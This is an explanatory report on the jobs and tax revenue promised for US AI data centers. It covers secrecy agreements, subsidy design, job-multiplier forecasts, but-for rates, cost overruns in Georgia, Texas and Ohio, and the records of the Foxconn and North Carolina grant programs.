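# How promised jobs and tax revenue affect public acceptance of AI data centers

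## What is promised when a data center is proposed

A data center is an industrial building full of computer servers and the power, cooling and network equipment that keeps them running day and night. Most look like warehouses, and they handle websites, email, video streaming and card payments. The servers in an AI data center contain many graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, which suits them to training AI models and responding to users. GPUs draw more power than ordinary processors, and the industry usually describes a facility's size in megawatts. A Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about 10 megawatts, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit staff. A large data center uses 100 or more, and some planned campuses will use over 1,000.

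In the United States, a company that wants to build a data center needs land, electricity and, in most places, some form of local consent. It usually also asks for tax breaks. In return it promises jobs, tax revenue, roads and pipes, and sometimes cash.

A hyperscale data center is a very large facility that runs the computing of one cloud or AI company, such as Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft. The company may build the facility itself or lease all of it from a developer. The owner of a colocation data center leases space and power to other companies, often twenty or more, which bring their own servers and technicians. The owner's forecasts of jobs and tax revenue therefore depend partly on its tenants' hiring and purchases. Cloud services need to be close to their customers, but a company can train an AI model far from any city, so remote counties can now compete for projects that used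 to go elsewhere.

A data center employs far more people during construction than in operation. Industry representatives told JLARC that about 1,500 workers are on site at the peak of construction, grading land, erecting steel, pulling cable and fitting cooling pipes. One building takes 12 to 18 months and a full campus five years or more, so a campus with several buildings under way can employ thousands for a few years. Once the servers are running, a typical building of 250,000 square feet needs about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors such as electricians and guards. That is one worker per 5,000 square feet, compared with one per 650 in some distribution centers. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026) reports studies that found between 12 and 30 temporary construction jobs for every permanent one, a drop that local critics call the "employment cliff".

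### The stages of a deal

Much of a deal happens before the public hears of it. In Boyce, a town of about 1,000 people in central Louisiana, the Dallas developer Applied Digital is building a $3.6 billion campus that will draw 300 megawatts in its first phase. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) gives the dates. People at the state's economic development agency signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs, contracts to keep what the other side shares secret) in December 2024. Residents began hearing rumors in late 2025 but could not get answers. The state-created local board that negotiated the deal signed its own NDAs in January 2026 and approved the project on April 23, at a public meeting with little discussion. The state announced it in May. An angry town hall followed in June, and by late August earthmovers were clearing the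 ground.

The developer first looks for large, flat parcels near high-voltage lines, often in several counties at once and under a code name. In Texas, technology companies also use shell companies to keep their names out of public filings, The Texas Tribune found. A landowner may be the first local person to hear about a project. In *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, Kainz (2025) describes a visitor who asked a Kentucky farmer to sign an NDA in exchange for limited information about a project, not including the company's name. The farmer refused. A public meeting followed five months later.

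Subsidy talks come next, alongside talks over power and permits. In *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity*, Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026) describe local officials rushing through all of this at once because they fear losing the project to a neighbor. They say community benefits are often added at the end to make the deal more appealing. The governor or the company then announces the project, along with the total investment and job numbers.

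Residents usually get a formal say during zoning. If the local code already allows data centers on the land "by right", staff can approve the plan without a hearing. If it does not, the developer needs a rezoning or a special permit, and the council or planning commission must hold a public hearing first. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers, ended by-right approval in March 2025, though GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026) notes that applications already on file stayed under the old rule. After zoning, the project needs permits, including environmental permits for its diesel backup generators, before construction and then operation can begin. The first servers in Boyce could be running by mid-2027.

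Residents usually learn of a project between the subsidy talks and the zoning vote. In Pine Island, Minnesota, residents found out in September 2025, and the city approved the project in January 2026. One resident said, in an account published by the Minnesota House of Representatives, that the city and the developer had known for more than two years. In Farmington, Minnesota, the public heard only when an application reached the city council. In Boyce, the announcement came after the board's vote. Elected officials can also learn late. Type Investigations (2026) quotes a Louisiana state representative who did not know about an Amazon data center in his parish until it was announced.

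These cases come mostly from reporting on projects that people were already fighting, so they may overstate how late residents typically learn of a project. But such cases are not rare. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and a colleague found NDAs in at least 25 of the 31 Virginia projects they surveyed. Wisconsin Watch's *At least four local governments in Wisconsin signed data center secrecy deals* found NDAs in four of seven major projects there and secrecy in the other three, which suggests that banning NDAs would not by itself mean residents learn sooner. *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026) reports that lawmakers in more than a dozen states have introduced such bans, but that by August 2026 only Delaware's legislature had passed any data center transparency measure.

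Louisiana's economic development secretary says companies would not share their plans without a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). Applied Digital's chief executive cites securities law, because news of a new campus can move a listed company's share price, but concedes that the practice "just feels sneaky to people". Officials in Calvert County, Maryland, told The BayNet that their agreements do not limit public participation once a project enters formal review. Even so, residents may have little left to decide if the subsidy terms are settled by then. West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, signed no NDAs for a $10 billion data center and posted the whole contract online. Residents there know what the tax incentives are, though they still worry about them, as well as about water and power.

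Opponents of a data center do not always lose when they learn of the proposal late. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that county officials have repeatedly voted against rezoning land for a data center in Anthony Township, Pennsylvania.

### What governments give

The largest subsidy is usually an exemption from sales tax on servers and other equipment and, in some states, on electricity or building materials. It is worth so much because the equipment is expensive and operators replace their computers about every five years. In Virginia, computing and mechanical equipment makes up 68 percent of data center investment, compared with about 20 percent for construction. To qualify in most of Virginia, a data center must invest $150 million and create 50 jobs paying at least one and a half times the local average wage. McWard (2026), in *Data Centers*, counts 38 states with tax incentives for data centers,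 but that number is changing. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities reports that Maine has repealed all of its data center subsidies and that the governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio have paused theirs.

Some dispute that the exemption is a subsidy. The National Taxpayers Union points out that states generally exempt manufacturers' machinery from sales tax as part of ordinary tax design, without asking for job pledges. On that view, data centers get the same exemption as factories but face more requirements. The argument has some force as tax theory, but the state still forgoes the same amount of revenue. Where a legislature has made jobs and investment conditions of the exemption, it is fair to ask whether the companies met them.

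A property tax abatement reduces the property tax a project would otherwise owe. It is usually local and lasts for years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* compares ten signed agreements between developers and local governments, in which abatements take many forms. Marysville, Ohio, exempts each new building entirely for 15 years. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, collects the tax and then rebates 70 percent of it over 20 years. In Warrenton, Missouri, the city takes legal title to the equipment and leases it back to the developer, which removes the equipment from the tax rolls. The developer instead makes "payments in lieu of taxes", which for most taxing bodies equal a quarter of the normal bill.

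Governments also offer incentives other than tax breaks for particular projects. Some Virginia counties have cut their tax rate on all computer equipment to attract the industry. Mississippi gave an Amazon project nearly $300 million in workforce training and infrastructure. Frederick County, Maryland, agreed to freeze its zoning rules for a developer during construction, which costs no money but binds later councils.

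### What developers promise

Construction jobs are the largest job number in most announcements and the least risky to promise, because a data center can't be built without workers. It is less certain that those workers will be local. The developer in Pima County, Arizona, wrote about prioritizing local union labor, but the agreement contains no binding requirement to hire locally.

The number of permanent jobs promised, meaning jobs at the data center once it operates, varies widely. McWard puts the usual figure at 10 to 20. The figure for Applied Digital's project in Boyce is 200. Government Technology's *Data Center Projects and the Benefits They Promise the Public* reports at least 1,250 for Amazon's $20 billion plan for Pennsylvania, and OpenAI expects more than 1,000 long-term jobs at its campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin. The figures differ partly because some cover one building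 and others cover a whole campus or several. At JLARC's ratio, 1,000 permanent jobs would need about five million square feet of data center.

These numbers also vary in how legally binding they are. In Marysville's agreement, the figure of about 50 permanent jobs is expressly a good-faith estimate. El Paso, Texas, made its tax rebates conditional on 50 jobs and $800 million of investment, and can reduce them if the developer falls short. Warrenton requires 70 jobs at an average wage of at least $100,000, with extra payments if those jobs are not created. Terms like those in El Paso and Warrenton are called clawbacks. They let a government recover or cancel a subsidy when a company does not keep its promises.

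Local officials often care most about the promised property tax. A data center puts hundreds of millions of dollars of taxable property on a site while adding few children to the schools and few cars to the roads. In St. Louis, where the developer agreed not to seek a tax abatement, the revenue was projected at $432 million over ten years.

Data center deals differ in how much of the infrastructure the developer pays for. In Festus, Missouri, the developer pays for all water and sewer improvements. In Cedar Rapids, the city designs and builds the public improvements, and the developer covers little beyond the cost of easements.

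The last kind of promise is money or services outside the tax system, often through a community benefit agreement. This is a contract in which a developer commits to payments, hiring or other terms for a locality. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, negotiated $20 million, guaranteed by a letter of credit and split equally between a community foundation and a clean energy fund. Microsoft has paired its Wisconsin campus with a program to train more than 1,000 students for data center work. Cash payments need to be considered alongside the tax terms. Cedar Rapids will receive $18 million for a community fund over the life of its project, but will rebate an estimated $529 million in property tax. In Festus, $40 million in community payments and $5 million for a fire station depend on the developer receiving its tax abatement.

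### Who gains and who gives up revenue

The level of government that grants the biggest tax break is often not the one that collects the new tax. Suppose a Virginia data center buys $150 million of computer equipment. The state's 4.3 percent sales tax would be $6.45 million and the county's 1 percent would be $1.5 million, but the sales tax exemption eliminates both. The county still taxes the equipment as property every year. JLARC calculated that, on this amount of equipment, different counties would collect between $0.4 million and $10.8 million over five years, depending on their tax rates and depreciation rules.

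| Millions of dollars over five years | State | High-tax county | Low-tax county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales tax given up | 6.45 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Property tax on equipment | 0 | 10.8 | 0.4 |
| Balance | −6.45 | +9.3 | −1.1 |

The table leaves out a smaller regional sales tax, the county's tax on land and buildings, and the state income tax on workers. It still shows why a county board can have good reason to welcome a project that costs the state money. An abatement at Warrenton's rate of 75 percent would cut the high-tax county's revenue from $10.8 million to $2.7 million.

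The arithmetic also assumes that the company would have built in Virginia without the exemption. If the company built there because of the exemption, the state lost no revenue by granting it, since there would otherwise have been no equipment to tax. Economists use the term "but-for rate" for the share of subsidized projects that would not have come without the subsidy. Suppose a state subsidizes ten data centers with 50 permanent jobs each, and three of them would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The but-for rate is 30 percent. Only 150 of the 500 jobs are attributable to the subsidy, and the state gave up revenue on seven projects it would have had anyway. JLARC considers it impossible to determine precisely how much the exemption affects where companies build, though the companies say it matters a great deal.

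Announcements nearly always give the gross number of jobs, which counts every job at or linked to a project. The net number subtracts jobs lost or displaced elsewhere in the area. If an electrician leaves a local contractor for the data center and the contractor cannot replace her, the project has added one gross job but no net jobs.

### From forecast to belief

The 200 permanent jobs promised in Boyce are a forecast made before there was a building, by a method that may be good or bad. An office in Louisiana may eventually count the jobs, and may or may not be able to recover money if there are too few. Residents have to decide whether to believe the number long before anyone can check it. The quality of the forecast, the number of jobs created, the enforcement of the promise and residents' belief in it each need separate evidence, because a town may welcome a project based on a forecast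 that nobody ever checks, or doubt a promise that the company later keeps. Believing the forecast may also not be enough for residents to accept the project. Shannon McManus, a former sheriff's deputy who livestreamed the town hall, told NPR "it's good that we're gonna have jobs locally, hopefully that happens", but objected that the information came after the decision.

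## How job and revenue forecasts are made, and how far they have missed

A developer can estimate permanent jobs, such as the 200 promised in Boyce, by counting the positions it will need to fill on each shift. Consultants often use an input-output model to multiply that number to include jobs at suppliers, restaurants and shops. The model traces a project's spending through a table of how much each industry buys from every other. Officials forecast the cost of tax breaks separately, by estimating what companies will buy and applying the tax rate. The job forecasts are usually too high as estimates of the net gain to a place, while the forecasts of tax break costs were far too low in Texas and Ohio.

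### From 100 jobs to 250

An analyst starts with the project's own payroll and spending. The jobs on that payroll are the direct effect. The data center also buys electricity, repairs, security and cleaning supplies, which supports jobs at its suppliers and at their suppliers. Those jobs are the indirect effect. All these workers spend their wages on rent, groceries and haircuts, and the jobs this spending supports are the induced effect. The multiplier is the total number of jobs divided by the number of direct jobs.

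Suppose a data center employs 100 people, and each job supports 0.6 of another job in the same county through suppliers and household spending. The 100 jobs support 60 more, those 60 support 36 more, and so on, with each round smaller than the last. The total, including the original 100, is 100 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 250 jobs, so the multiplier is 2.5.

A real model replaces the 0.6 with a table, A, showing how many cents' worth of each industry's product goes into a dollar of every other industry's output. If d is the project's spending in each industry, total output is x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where I is the matrix equivalent of the number 1. This formula adds up the same shrinking rounds for hundreds of industries at once. Households count as one more industry in the table, selling labor and buying consumer goods.

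The formula assumes that every electrician the project hires would otherwise be out of work, that every supplier has spare capacity, and that wages and prices stay fixed. This is a reasonable approximation in a county with high unemployment, but a poor one where electricians are scarce and the project has to hire them away from other employers.

| What happens in the county | Calculation | Jobs |
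|---|---|---|
| All the workers were idle and each job supports 0.6 of another | 100 ÷ (1 − 0.6) | 250 |
| Half of the follow-on spending goes to suppliers and shops outside the county | 100 ÷ (1 − 0.3) | 143 |
| In addition, 40 of the 100 workers leave local employers who cannot replace them | 60 ÷ (1 − 0.3) | 86 |

In the last row, the county gains fewer jobs than the data center employs. The numbers are invented, and a better-paid worker would spend more than the table allows for, but both adjustments are common. Economists call spending outside the area "leakage". The amount depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. A supplier in Atlanta counts as local in a study of Georgia but not in a study of a rural Georgia county. A multiplier calculated for a state is therefore usually too high for a county.

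The amount an analyst counts as local spending can affect a forecast even more than the multiplier. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a study of Georgia's sales tax exemption, estimates that each $1 million of data center construction supports 8.5 jobs in the state, including indirect and induced ones. Applying that ratio to the whole cost of a $1 billion campus gives 8,500 jobs. But servers are mostly imported and add little to a state's economy beyond shipping and setup. If construction is about 20 percent of the investment, as JLARC found in Virginia, the ratio should apply to only $200 million, which gives 1,700 jobs.

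### The Georgia evaluation and its correction

Georgia has exempted data center equipment and some building materials from sales tax since 2018. A 2024 law requires evaluations of tax breaks like this one to estimate how much of the activity would have happened without them. The state's audit department hired the University of Georgia's Carl Vinson Institute of Government, where Justice and Shepherd work, to evaluate the exemption. A 2022 study relied on press releases, company websites and interviews, because too few companies used the exemption for the state to release their tax data. By 2025 the revenue department could provide information on 34 data centers that had used the exemption or applied for it.

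Justice and Shepherd estimated construction spending of $3.3 billion in 2025 and entered it into IMPLAN, a widely used commercial input-output model. They adjusted server purchases for leakage and modeled the operation of finished data centers separately. They estimated that construction accounted for 28,350 jobs (15,809 direct, 4,954 indirect and 7,587 induced) and operations for 5,471 (1,873 direct, 1,815 indirect and 1,783 induced). These gross figures cover all the state's data center activity, regardless of what brought it there.

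The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts published its own summary on Christmas Eve 2025. According to GPB, Georgia's public broadcaster, the summary presented the gross totals as what the state received in exchange for $474 million in tax breaks. In January the department replaced those totals with much lower figures, which now appear in its *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025).

| Georgia, 2025 | Gross figure, December 2025 | Corrected summary, January 2026 |
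|---|---|---|
| Construction jobs | 28,350 | 8,505 |
| Construction, value added | $3.35 billion | $1.01 billion |
| Construction, output | $6.22 billion | $1.87 billion |
| Operations jobs | 5,471 | 1,641 |
| Operations, value added | $823 million | $247 million |
| Operations, output | $1.44 billion | $433 million |

The gross output figures come from the full study. Gross output is the largest measure and the one news stories quote most, but it counts some activity twice. If a builder sells a $100 million building containing $40 million of Georgia steel, gross output is $140 million because it includes the steel twice. Value added, which counts the steel once, is $100 million.

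GPB reported that the department did not explain the error and that the tables in the full study still had the old numbers. Each corrected figure is 30 percent of the old one, and 30 percent is the study's but-for rate. Justice and Shepherd estimate that this share of data center activity came to Georgia because of the exemption and that the other 70 percent would have come without it. The full study's tables did not need to change, because they are estimates of gross activity, which includes that 70 percent. The lower numbers are an estimate of how many jobs are attributable to the subsidy, not of how many people work on Georgia's data centers.

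The result depends heavily on that percentage. The 2022 study assumed 90 percent, based on earlier work by JLARC and on industry representatives who said that lacking an incentive could "kill the deal". At 90 percent, the construction figure would be 25,515 jobs instead of 8,505. Justice and Shepherd estimated a new rate with a fixed-effects regression on national data, which compares changes over time within each place so that lasting differences between places, such as climate, don't affect the estimate. They also accounted for electricity prices, wages, labor supply and competing tax breaks in nearby states.

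The 30 percent figure is better than a borrowed assumption because it is estimated from data, but it is still uncertain. Justice and Shepherd did not have worker counts for every data center, so they estimated employment from floor area. Their method also can't rule out that some states passed exemptions just as developers were starting to arrive, which would make the exemptions look more effective than they were.

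The corrected figures still include workers whom the projects hired away from other Georgia employers, so they are not net jobs. Most of the jobs are also temporary. Thirty percent of the 1,873 direct operations jobs is about 560 permanent jobs inside data centers statewide.

Justice and Shepherd still find a positive economic return of $2.86 in value added for each dollar of state revenue given up between 2018 and 2030. But value added is income to businesses and households, and the state collects only a small part of it. In fiscal 2025, the exemption cost Georgia $474.2 million, and the activity attributed to it brought in $41.5 million in state tax. The return also depends on continual building. Justice and Shepherd note that the effect of a single data center would fall sharply once construction ended. The balance is different for local governments because they tax the property. The Georgia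 Department of Audits and Accounts puts the property tax bill for a typical three-building complex near Atlanta at $33.6 million, of which local governments abate $5.9 million.

Justice and Shepherd also modeled what would have happened if Georgia had collected the $474 million and spent it on schools, health care and other services. That spending would have supported about 10,400 jobs, slightly more than the 10,146 in the corrected summary, but generated less than half as much value added. The comparison overstates the benefits of public spending because Georgia could not have taxed equipment that came only because of the exemption. If that was true of 30 percent of the activity, the state would have had about $332 million to spend, enough for roughly 7,300 jobs at the same ratio.

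### What Texas and Ohio expected to lose

| | Official forecast | Later official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, two-year budget | $14.6 million (2014–15) | $3.3 billion, projected (2028–29) |
| Ohio, 2024 | $130.4 million (fiscal year) | $554.9 million (calendar year) |
| Ohio, 2025 | $135.8 million (fiscal year) | $1,568.7 million (calendar year) |

*Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits the state* (Gainey, 2026) reports that lawmakers expected to lose at most $14 million over two years when they created the exemption. That number comes from the Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 83rd Legislative Regular Session* (2013), which estimated a cost of $14.6 million for the first two years. This was an estimate for a new program, not a ceiling, and the same note projected that the annual cost would rise from $5.4 million in 2014 to $16.9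 million in 2018, the last year it covered. The $3.3 billion figure, from the Texas Senate Committee on Finance's *Minutes* (2026), is also a projection.

Comparing the 2013 figure with the new projection somewhat exaggerates the forecasting error because the two are 14 years apart. The Senate committee is also studying two sections of the tax code, and the 2013 note covered only one, so later legislation may account for some of the growth. The budget analysts counted only data centers they expected to come without the exemption, so the new projection is a broader measure if it covers all exempt purchases. These differences are small next to the gap between the two figures. If Georgia's 70 percent held in Texas, the state would still lose $2.3 billion on projects that would have come anyway, about 160 times the 2013 figure.

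The analysts had expected one qualifying data center every 15 months. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the state's chief revenue estimator told senators in July 2026 about 59 more certifications since the 2025 projection, and that his office acknowledged the projection was almost certainly too low. A more recent forecast put the cost in fiscal 2025 at $130 million, but EnergyCapital HTX, a Houston business site, puts it at a little over $1 billion.

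The 2013 estimate also depended heavily on the terms of the bill. Eight days before the $14.6 million note, the Legislative Budget Board had estimated the cost of an earlier version at $83.5 million for the same two years. The later version raised the required investment from $150 million to $200 million and limited each qualifying data center to a single occupant.

Ohio's forecast error is easier to measure because the state has published actual costs. The Ohio Department of Taxation's *Tax Expenditure Report* forecast that the data center sales tax exemption would cost $130.4 million in fiscal 2024 and grow about 4 percent a year, to $148 million in fiscal 2027. The actual cost, which the department released in May 2026, was four times the forecast in 2024 and more than eleven times the forecast in 2025, according to CBS News' *Ohio data center tax break cost $1.4 billion more than expected*.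 The 2025 cost implies about $27 billion of exempt purchases at the state's 5.75 percent rate. Local governments gave up another $446 million of sales tax that year, according to Signal Ohio (2026).

The multiple of eleven needs adjusting because the Ohio Senate's *Smith Calls for Immediate Termination of Data Center Tax Break* (2026) reports actual costs by calendar year, while Ohio's fiscal 2025 ended in June. The average of the two calendar years, about $1.06 billion, roughly approximates the fiscal 2025 cost and is nearly eight times the forecast.

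A department spokesperson told Signal Ohio that use of the exemption had grown significantly since the forecast came out in November 2024. That growth helps explain 2025, but it explains little about fiscal 2024, which had already ended when the department published its estimate, unless nearly all of calendar 2024's purchases came in the second half. The department also could not publish earlier costs, because fewer than ten companies claimed the exemption and the figures would have revealed their tax information. Georgia's researchers had the same problem in 2022. When a few large companies receive most of a tax break, confidentiality rules make it hard for outsiders to check the official estimate.

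Outsiders could still have made a better forecast by reading company announcements. *Why are Ohio kids paying for data centers?* (2026), which Policy Matters Ohio wrote with the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First, reports that the think tank had warned that the cost could approach $1.6 billion. Its staff had noticed that the forecast left out large expansions by Amazon and Google. Both groups campaign against these subsidies, but the actual cost showed that the warning was correct.

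### Why the cost keeps growing

Unlike a fixed grant, a sales tax exemption grows with the company's purchases unless the law sets a cap. For Amazon's 2014 agreement with Ohio, the state estimated $77 million in tax breaks on $1.1 billion of investment, or 7 cents per dollar. The agreement lasts 40 years and covers the whole state. Amazon later said it would invest a total of $23 billion by 2029, and at the same rate the subsidy would be $1.6 billion. According to Policy Matters Ohio, the state did not have to approve or disclose the increase.

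Replacing equipment adds to the cost of the tax exemption even when a company builds nothing new. *Section 122.175* of the Ohio Revised Code counts replacement data center equipment as part of an eligible investment. If a data center has $1 billion of servers and replaces them every five years, each purchase saves the company $57.5 million in state tax. Over 40 years, the company would buy eight sets of servers and save $460 million, at constant prices, without adding any jobs there.

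AI has also made the equipment in each building more expensive. Officials in the early 2010s based their estimates on smaller data centers with cheaper machines, and their agreements set no limit in case this changed. A cost overrun does mean that companies invested more than expected, and construction employment will have risen too. But the number of permanent jobs depends mostly on the size and number of buildings rather than the price of servers.

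Long agreements also make the cost hard to reverse. When Ohio's Senate proposed ending the exemption, legislative analysts estimated that the change would be worth only $20 million a year, Signal Ohio reported. An economist at Policy Matters Ohio noted that the companies with the largest benefits already had long-term agreements. The governor's 2026 pause on new deals also leaves those agreements in place.

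### Who pays for the studies

Companies and industry groups commission many of the job studies. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, worked with the accounting firm PwC on a national study, and a group of industry participants paid for one in Pennsylvania. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation commissioned a study that found $2.10 of state and local tax revenue for every dollar of incentives.

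The Ohio result depends on an unstated but-for rate. As Justice and Shepherd describe the study, data centers paid about $5.2 billion in tax from 2017 to 2024, for a net gain of $2.7 billion after incentives. The incentives therefore totaled $2.5 billion, and dividing the tax paid by that amount gives roughly the reported return. This calculation credits the incentives with all the tax that Ohio's data centers paid, as if none would have been built without them. At Georgia's but-for rate of 30 percent, the incentives would account for $1.6 billion of revenue, which is less than they cost. Critics can make the opposite error. Justice and Shepherd note that a Good Jobs First report on lost revenue appears to assume that subsidies attract no data centers.

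FGV Projetos is the consulting arm of the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a private Brazilian university and research institute. In July 2026, it estimated that a 100-megawatt AI data center would involve 25 billion reais of investment and create about 12,560 direct and indirect jobs during construction and 1,860 permanent positions, according to a summary in *The Error of Generalizing Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts* (Santos Filho, 2026). Scala Data Centers, a developer, and the gas company Norgás commissioned the study, which uses an input-output table.

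The Brazilian figure of 1,860 permanent jobs is very high by American standards. Justice and Shepherd put direct employment across Georgia's operating data centers at 1,873, and the state had 63 active data centers in December 2025. The Brazilian figure may include jobs at suppliers, and labor costs differ between the countries. Still, anyone who expects 1,860 people to work at one site will probably be disappointed. An industry-funded estimate can be right, but whoever designs the study chooses what to count, and a press release can leave out the definitions.

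### What the models are good for

Input-output models are a sound way to estimate the gross activity linked to a project. If construction in Georgia needs 15,809 workers in one year, colleges can plan training and counties can plan for housing and traffic, whether or not a tax break attracted the projects. Santos Filho likewise presents the Brazilian figures as projections that readers should interpret according to the method behind them. He also argues that jobs on site are a narrow measure of a facility whose main purpose is to provide computing to other businesses. That is a fair point about the national economy, but it is little help to a county whose residents were promised work.

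The models also show which kinds of spending stay in a state. Georgia exempts servers, which come mostly from abroad, along with building materials that local contractors install. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts says the state could get more from the exemption by changing which items qualify or by requiring companies to invest more in activities with a larger effect inside Georgia.

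## What earlier subsidy deals delivered

Most subsidized AI data centers are too new for anyone to compare the forecasts with ten years of results. States have subsidized factories, offices and headquarters for much longer, and those deals show how many of the promised jobs appeared. They show less clearly how many of those jobs depended on the subsidy, because a company can hire everyone it said it would in a place it had already chosen.

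### Foxconn in Mount Pleasant

In 2017 Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that makes electronics for other brands, agreed to build a flat-screen factory in the village of Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. According to FOX6's *Details of new Foxconn, Wisconsin tax credit and jobs deal*, the state offered up to $2.85 billion in tax credits over 15 years if the company created 13,000 jobs and invested $10 billion.

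Almost four years later, Foxconn had hired fewer than 1,000 people in the state, according to WPR's *New State Deal With Foxconn Shrinks Tax Breaks From Billions To $80M*. PBS Wisconsin's *How much smaller is the new contract between Wisconsin and Foxconn* reports that the Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation (WEDC) had refused to pay credits because the company had not hired enough full-time workers. In April 2021 the state and Foxconn agreed on a much smaller contract, which they extended in November 2025. WEDC's *WEDC, Foxconn announce additional $569 million investment in Racine County* (2025) gives the later figures.

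| | 2017 contract | 2021 contract | Verified by end of 2024 | Target for 2029, set in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 13,000 | 1,454 | 1,242 | 2,616 |
| Investment | $10 billion | $672 million | $717 million | $1.2 billion |
| State tax credits | $2.85 billion | $80 million | $62.9 million | $96 million |
| Credits per job | $219,000 | $55,000 | $51,000 | $37,000 |

By the end of 2024, Foxconn had created about a tenth of the jobs it promised in 2017. Those jobs were 85 percent of the target in its 2021 contract, with a year left to meet it, and Foxconn had already exceeded that contract's investment target. So when a company says it has met its commitments, it matters which version of the contract it means.

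Even under the smaller contract, Foxconn qualified for most of the early money by building rather than hiring. WPR reported that for 2020 the company qualified for nearly $27 million for capital investment and a little over $2 million for 579 eligible jobs.

The state avoided paying most of the $2.85 billion in tax credits because it paid them only after checking results. But state and local governments had also spent money on land, roads and utilities for the factory Foxconn first described, and they could not delay that spending until the company hired people.

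In the summer of 2023 Microsoft paid Foxconn $50 million for part of the land in Racine County, the trade publication Megaproject reports. Microsoft planned a data center costing more than $1 billion and has since added a second to its plans, which now total more than $7 billion. Racine County may therefore end up with most of the $10 billion of investment it expected in 2017, but from a different company and with far fewer jobs. Supporters of the original deal could claim some credit, since data center developers look for large sites with roads and utilities, but Microsoft might have built nearby anyway.

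### Every job grant in one state

The Foxconn deal became famous because so little of the plan survived, so it is a poor guide to typical deals. North Carolina has published results for its whole Job Development Investment Grant program, which began in 2003 and covers factories, offices and headquarters. Each year, usually for up to 12 years, the state pays a company 10 to 80 percent of the income tax withheld from its new workers' wages, and the largest projects can get a higher percentage. According to the state Department of Commerce's *Job Development Investment Grant 2025 Annual Report*, a company receives nothing for a year in which it meets less than 80 percent of its requirements for jobs, wages and investment.

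The table below comes from the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *Economic Development Grant Report* (2024). It covers awards through June 2024, but most job counts are as of December 2022.

| Status | Deals | Jobs required | Jobs created | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 50 | 14,967 | 19,172 | 128% |
| Terminated after some payment | 96 | 31,422 | 17,907 | 57% |
| Terminated without payment | 91 | 31,707 | 2,298 | 7% |
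| Withdrawn by the company | 16 | 3,140 | not reported | – |
| Active | 173 | 63,788 | 26,261 | 41% |
| All | 426 | 145,024 | 65,638 | 45% |

The overall figure of 45 percent understates what the deals will deliver, because companies with active grants are still hiring. Companies in the 253 deals that had ended were supposed to create 81,236 jobs and created 39,377, or 48 percent, if the withdrawn projects created none. The shortfall against the original announcements was probably a little larger, because the state often sets the required number of jobs 10 percent below the company's projection.

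The companies that completed their grants created more jobs than the state required, while those that never qualified for a payment created hardly any, so a county with one project can't count on getting about half the jobs.

The John Locke Foundation, a North Carolina think tank that opposes these grants, used the state's figures for the following year, when 177 of the 449 deals awarded were active, 50 were completed and 222 were terminated or withdrawn. It concluded that 82 percent of the deals that had ended were failures. This counts a deal as a failure even if the company created hundreds of jobs before the state terminated it. Also, a grant lasts about 11 years, so a deal signed in 2018 can already have failed but is unlikely to have finished successfully. The failure rate for all 449 deals will be 49 percent if every active deal succeeds and 89 percent if none does. Even 49 percent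 is high for a program that selects companies individually.

The state paid only a small share of the money it had offered for deals that were not completed. It had announced $850 million for 91 deals that ended before it paid anything. On another 96 that ended after some payment, it paid $80 million of a possible $501 million. The completed grants cost $14,273 for each job created.

Paying afterward protects the budget, but it doesn't make announcements more accurate. Axios' *A record year for jobs announcements in North Carolina* (2025) reports more than 23,000 jobs announced under the program by late November, already a record. The companies' targets for the full year total 24,514 jobs, including 14,564 from one aircraft company, JetZero. The state also forecasts 28,222 indirect and induced jobs, which should fall by about half if only half of the promised jobs appear.

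### How many companies would have come anyway

Even a perfect count of jobs would not show how many depended on the grant. Companies know whether they would have come without it, but they can get a better offer by keeping quiet. In *Exit Options in Firm-Government Negotiations*, Jensen (2017) recounts how South Carolina raised its offer to BMW from $35 million to $150 million after Nebraska bid for the same plant. According to BMW's internal documents, Nebraska was not a contender.

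Researchers can't observe the same company with and without a subsidy, so every estimate of the but-for rate depends on a comparison, which can bias the estimate in either direction. Companies usually apply for hiring grants when they already plan to hire, so comparing them with other companies makes the grants look more effective than they are. Governments may offer more when their local economies are getting worse, so comparing them with governments that offer less can make subsidies look useless.

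In *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018), Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute in Michigan, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 American studies. He concluded that typical incentives change the decisions of between 2 and 25 percent of the companies that receive them, while the rest would have made a similar decision anyway.

The range is wide because the studies vary in quality. The Upjohn Institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives?* describes how Bartik sorted the estimates by their likely bias. The median was 23.5 percent among estimates that were probably too high, zero among those that were probably too low, and 3.4 percent among those with no obvious bias. The median of all the estimates was 12.7 percent. The benefits of an average incentive package slightly exceed its costs at 12.7 percent but fall short of them at 3.4 percent.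 Researchers have not been able to resolve this difference, so it is unclear whether the average subsidy is worth paying.

Jensen, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, inferred the rate from what companies were willing to give back. Under a Texas program called Chapter 313, a company that made a large enough investment could limit its school property taxes for ten years. A $1 billion plant in San Antonio might pay tax on only $100 million of its value, whether it employed 50 people or 500. The local school district had to approve the deal, but the state replaced its lost revenue, so districts had little reason to refuse. They bargained with companies for cash payments in return for approval.

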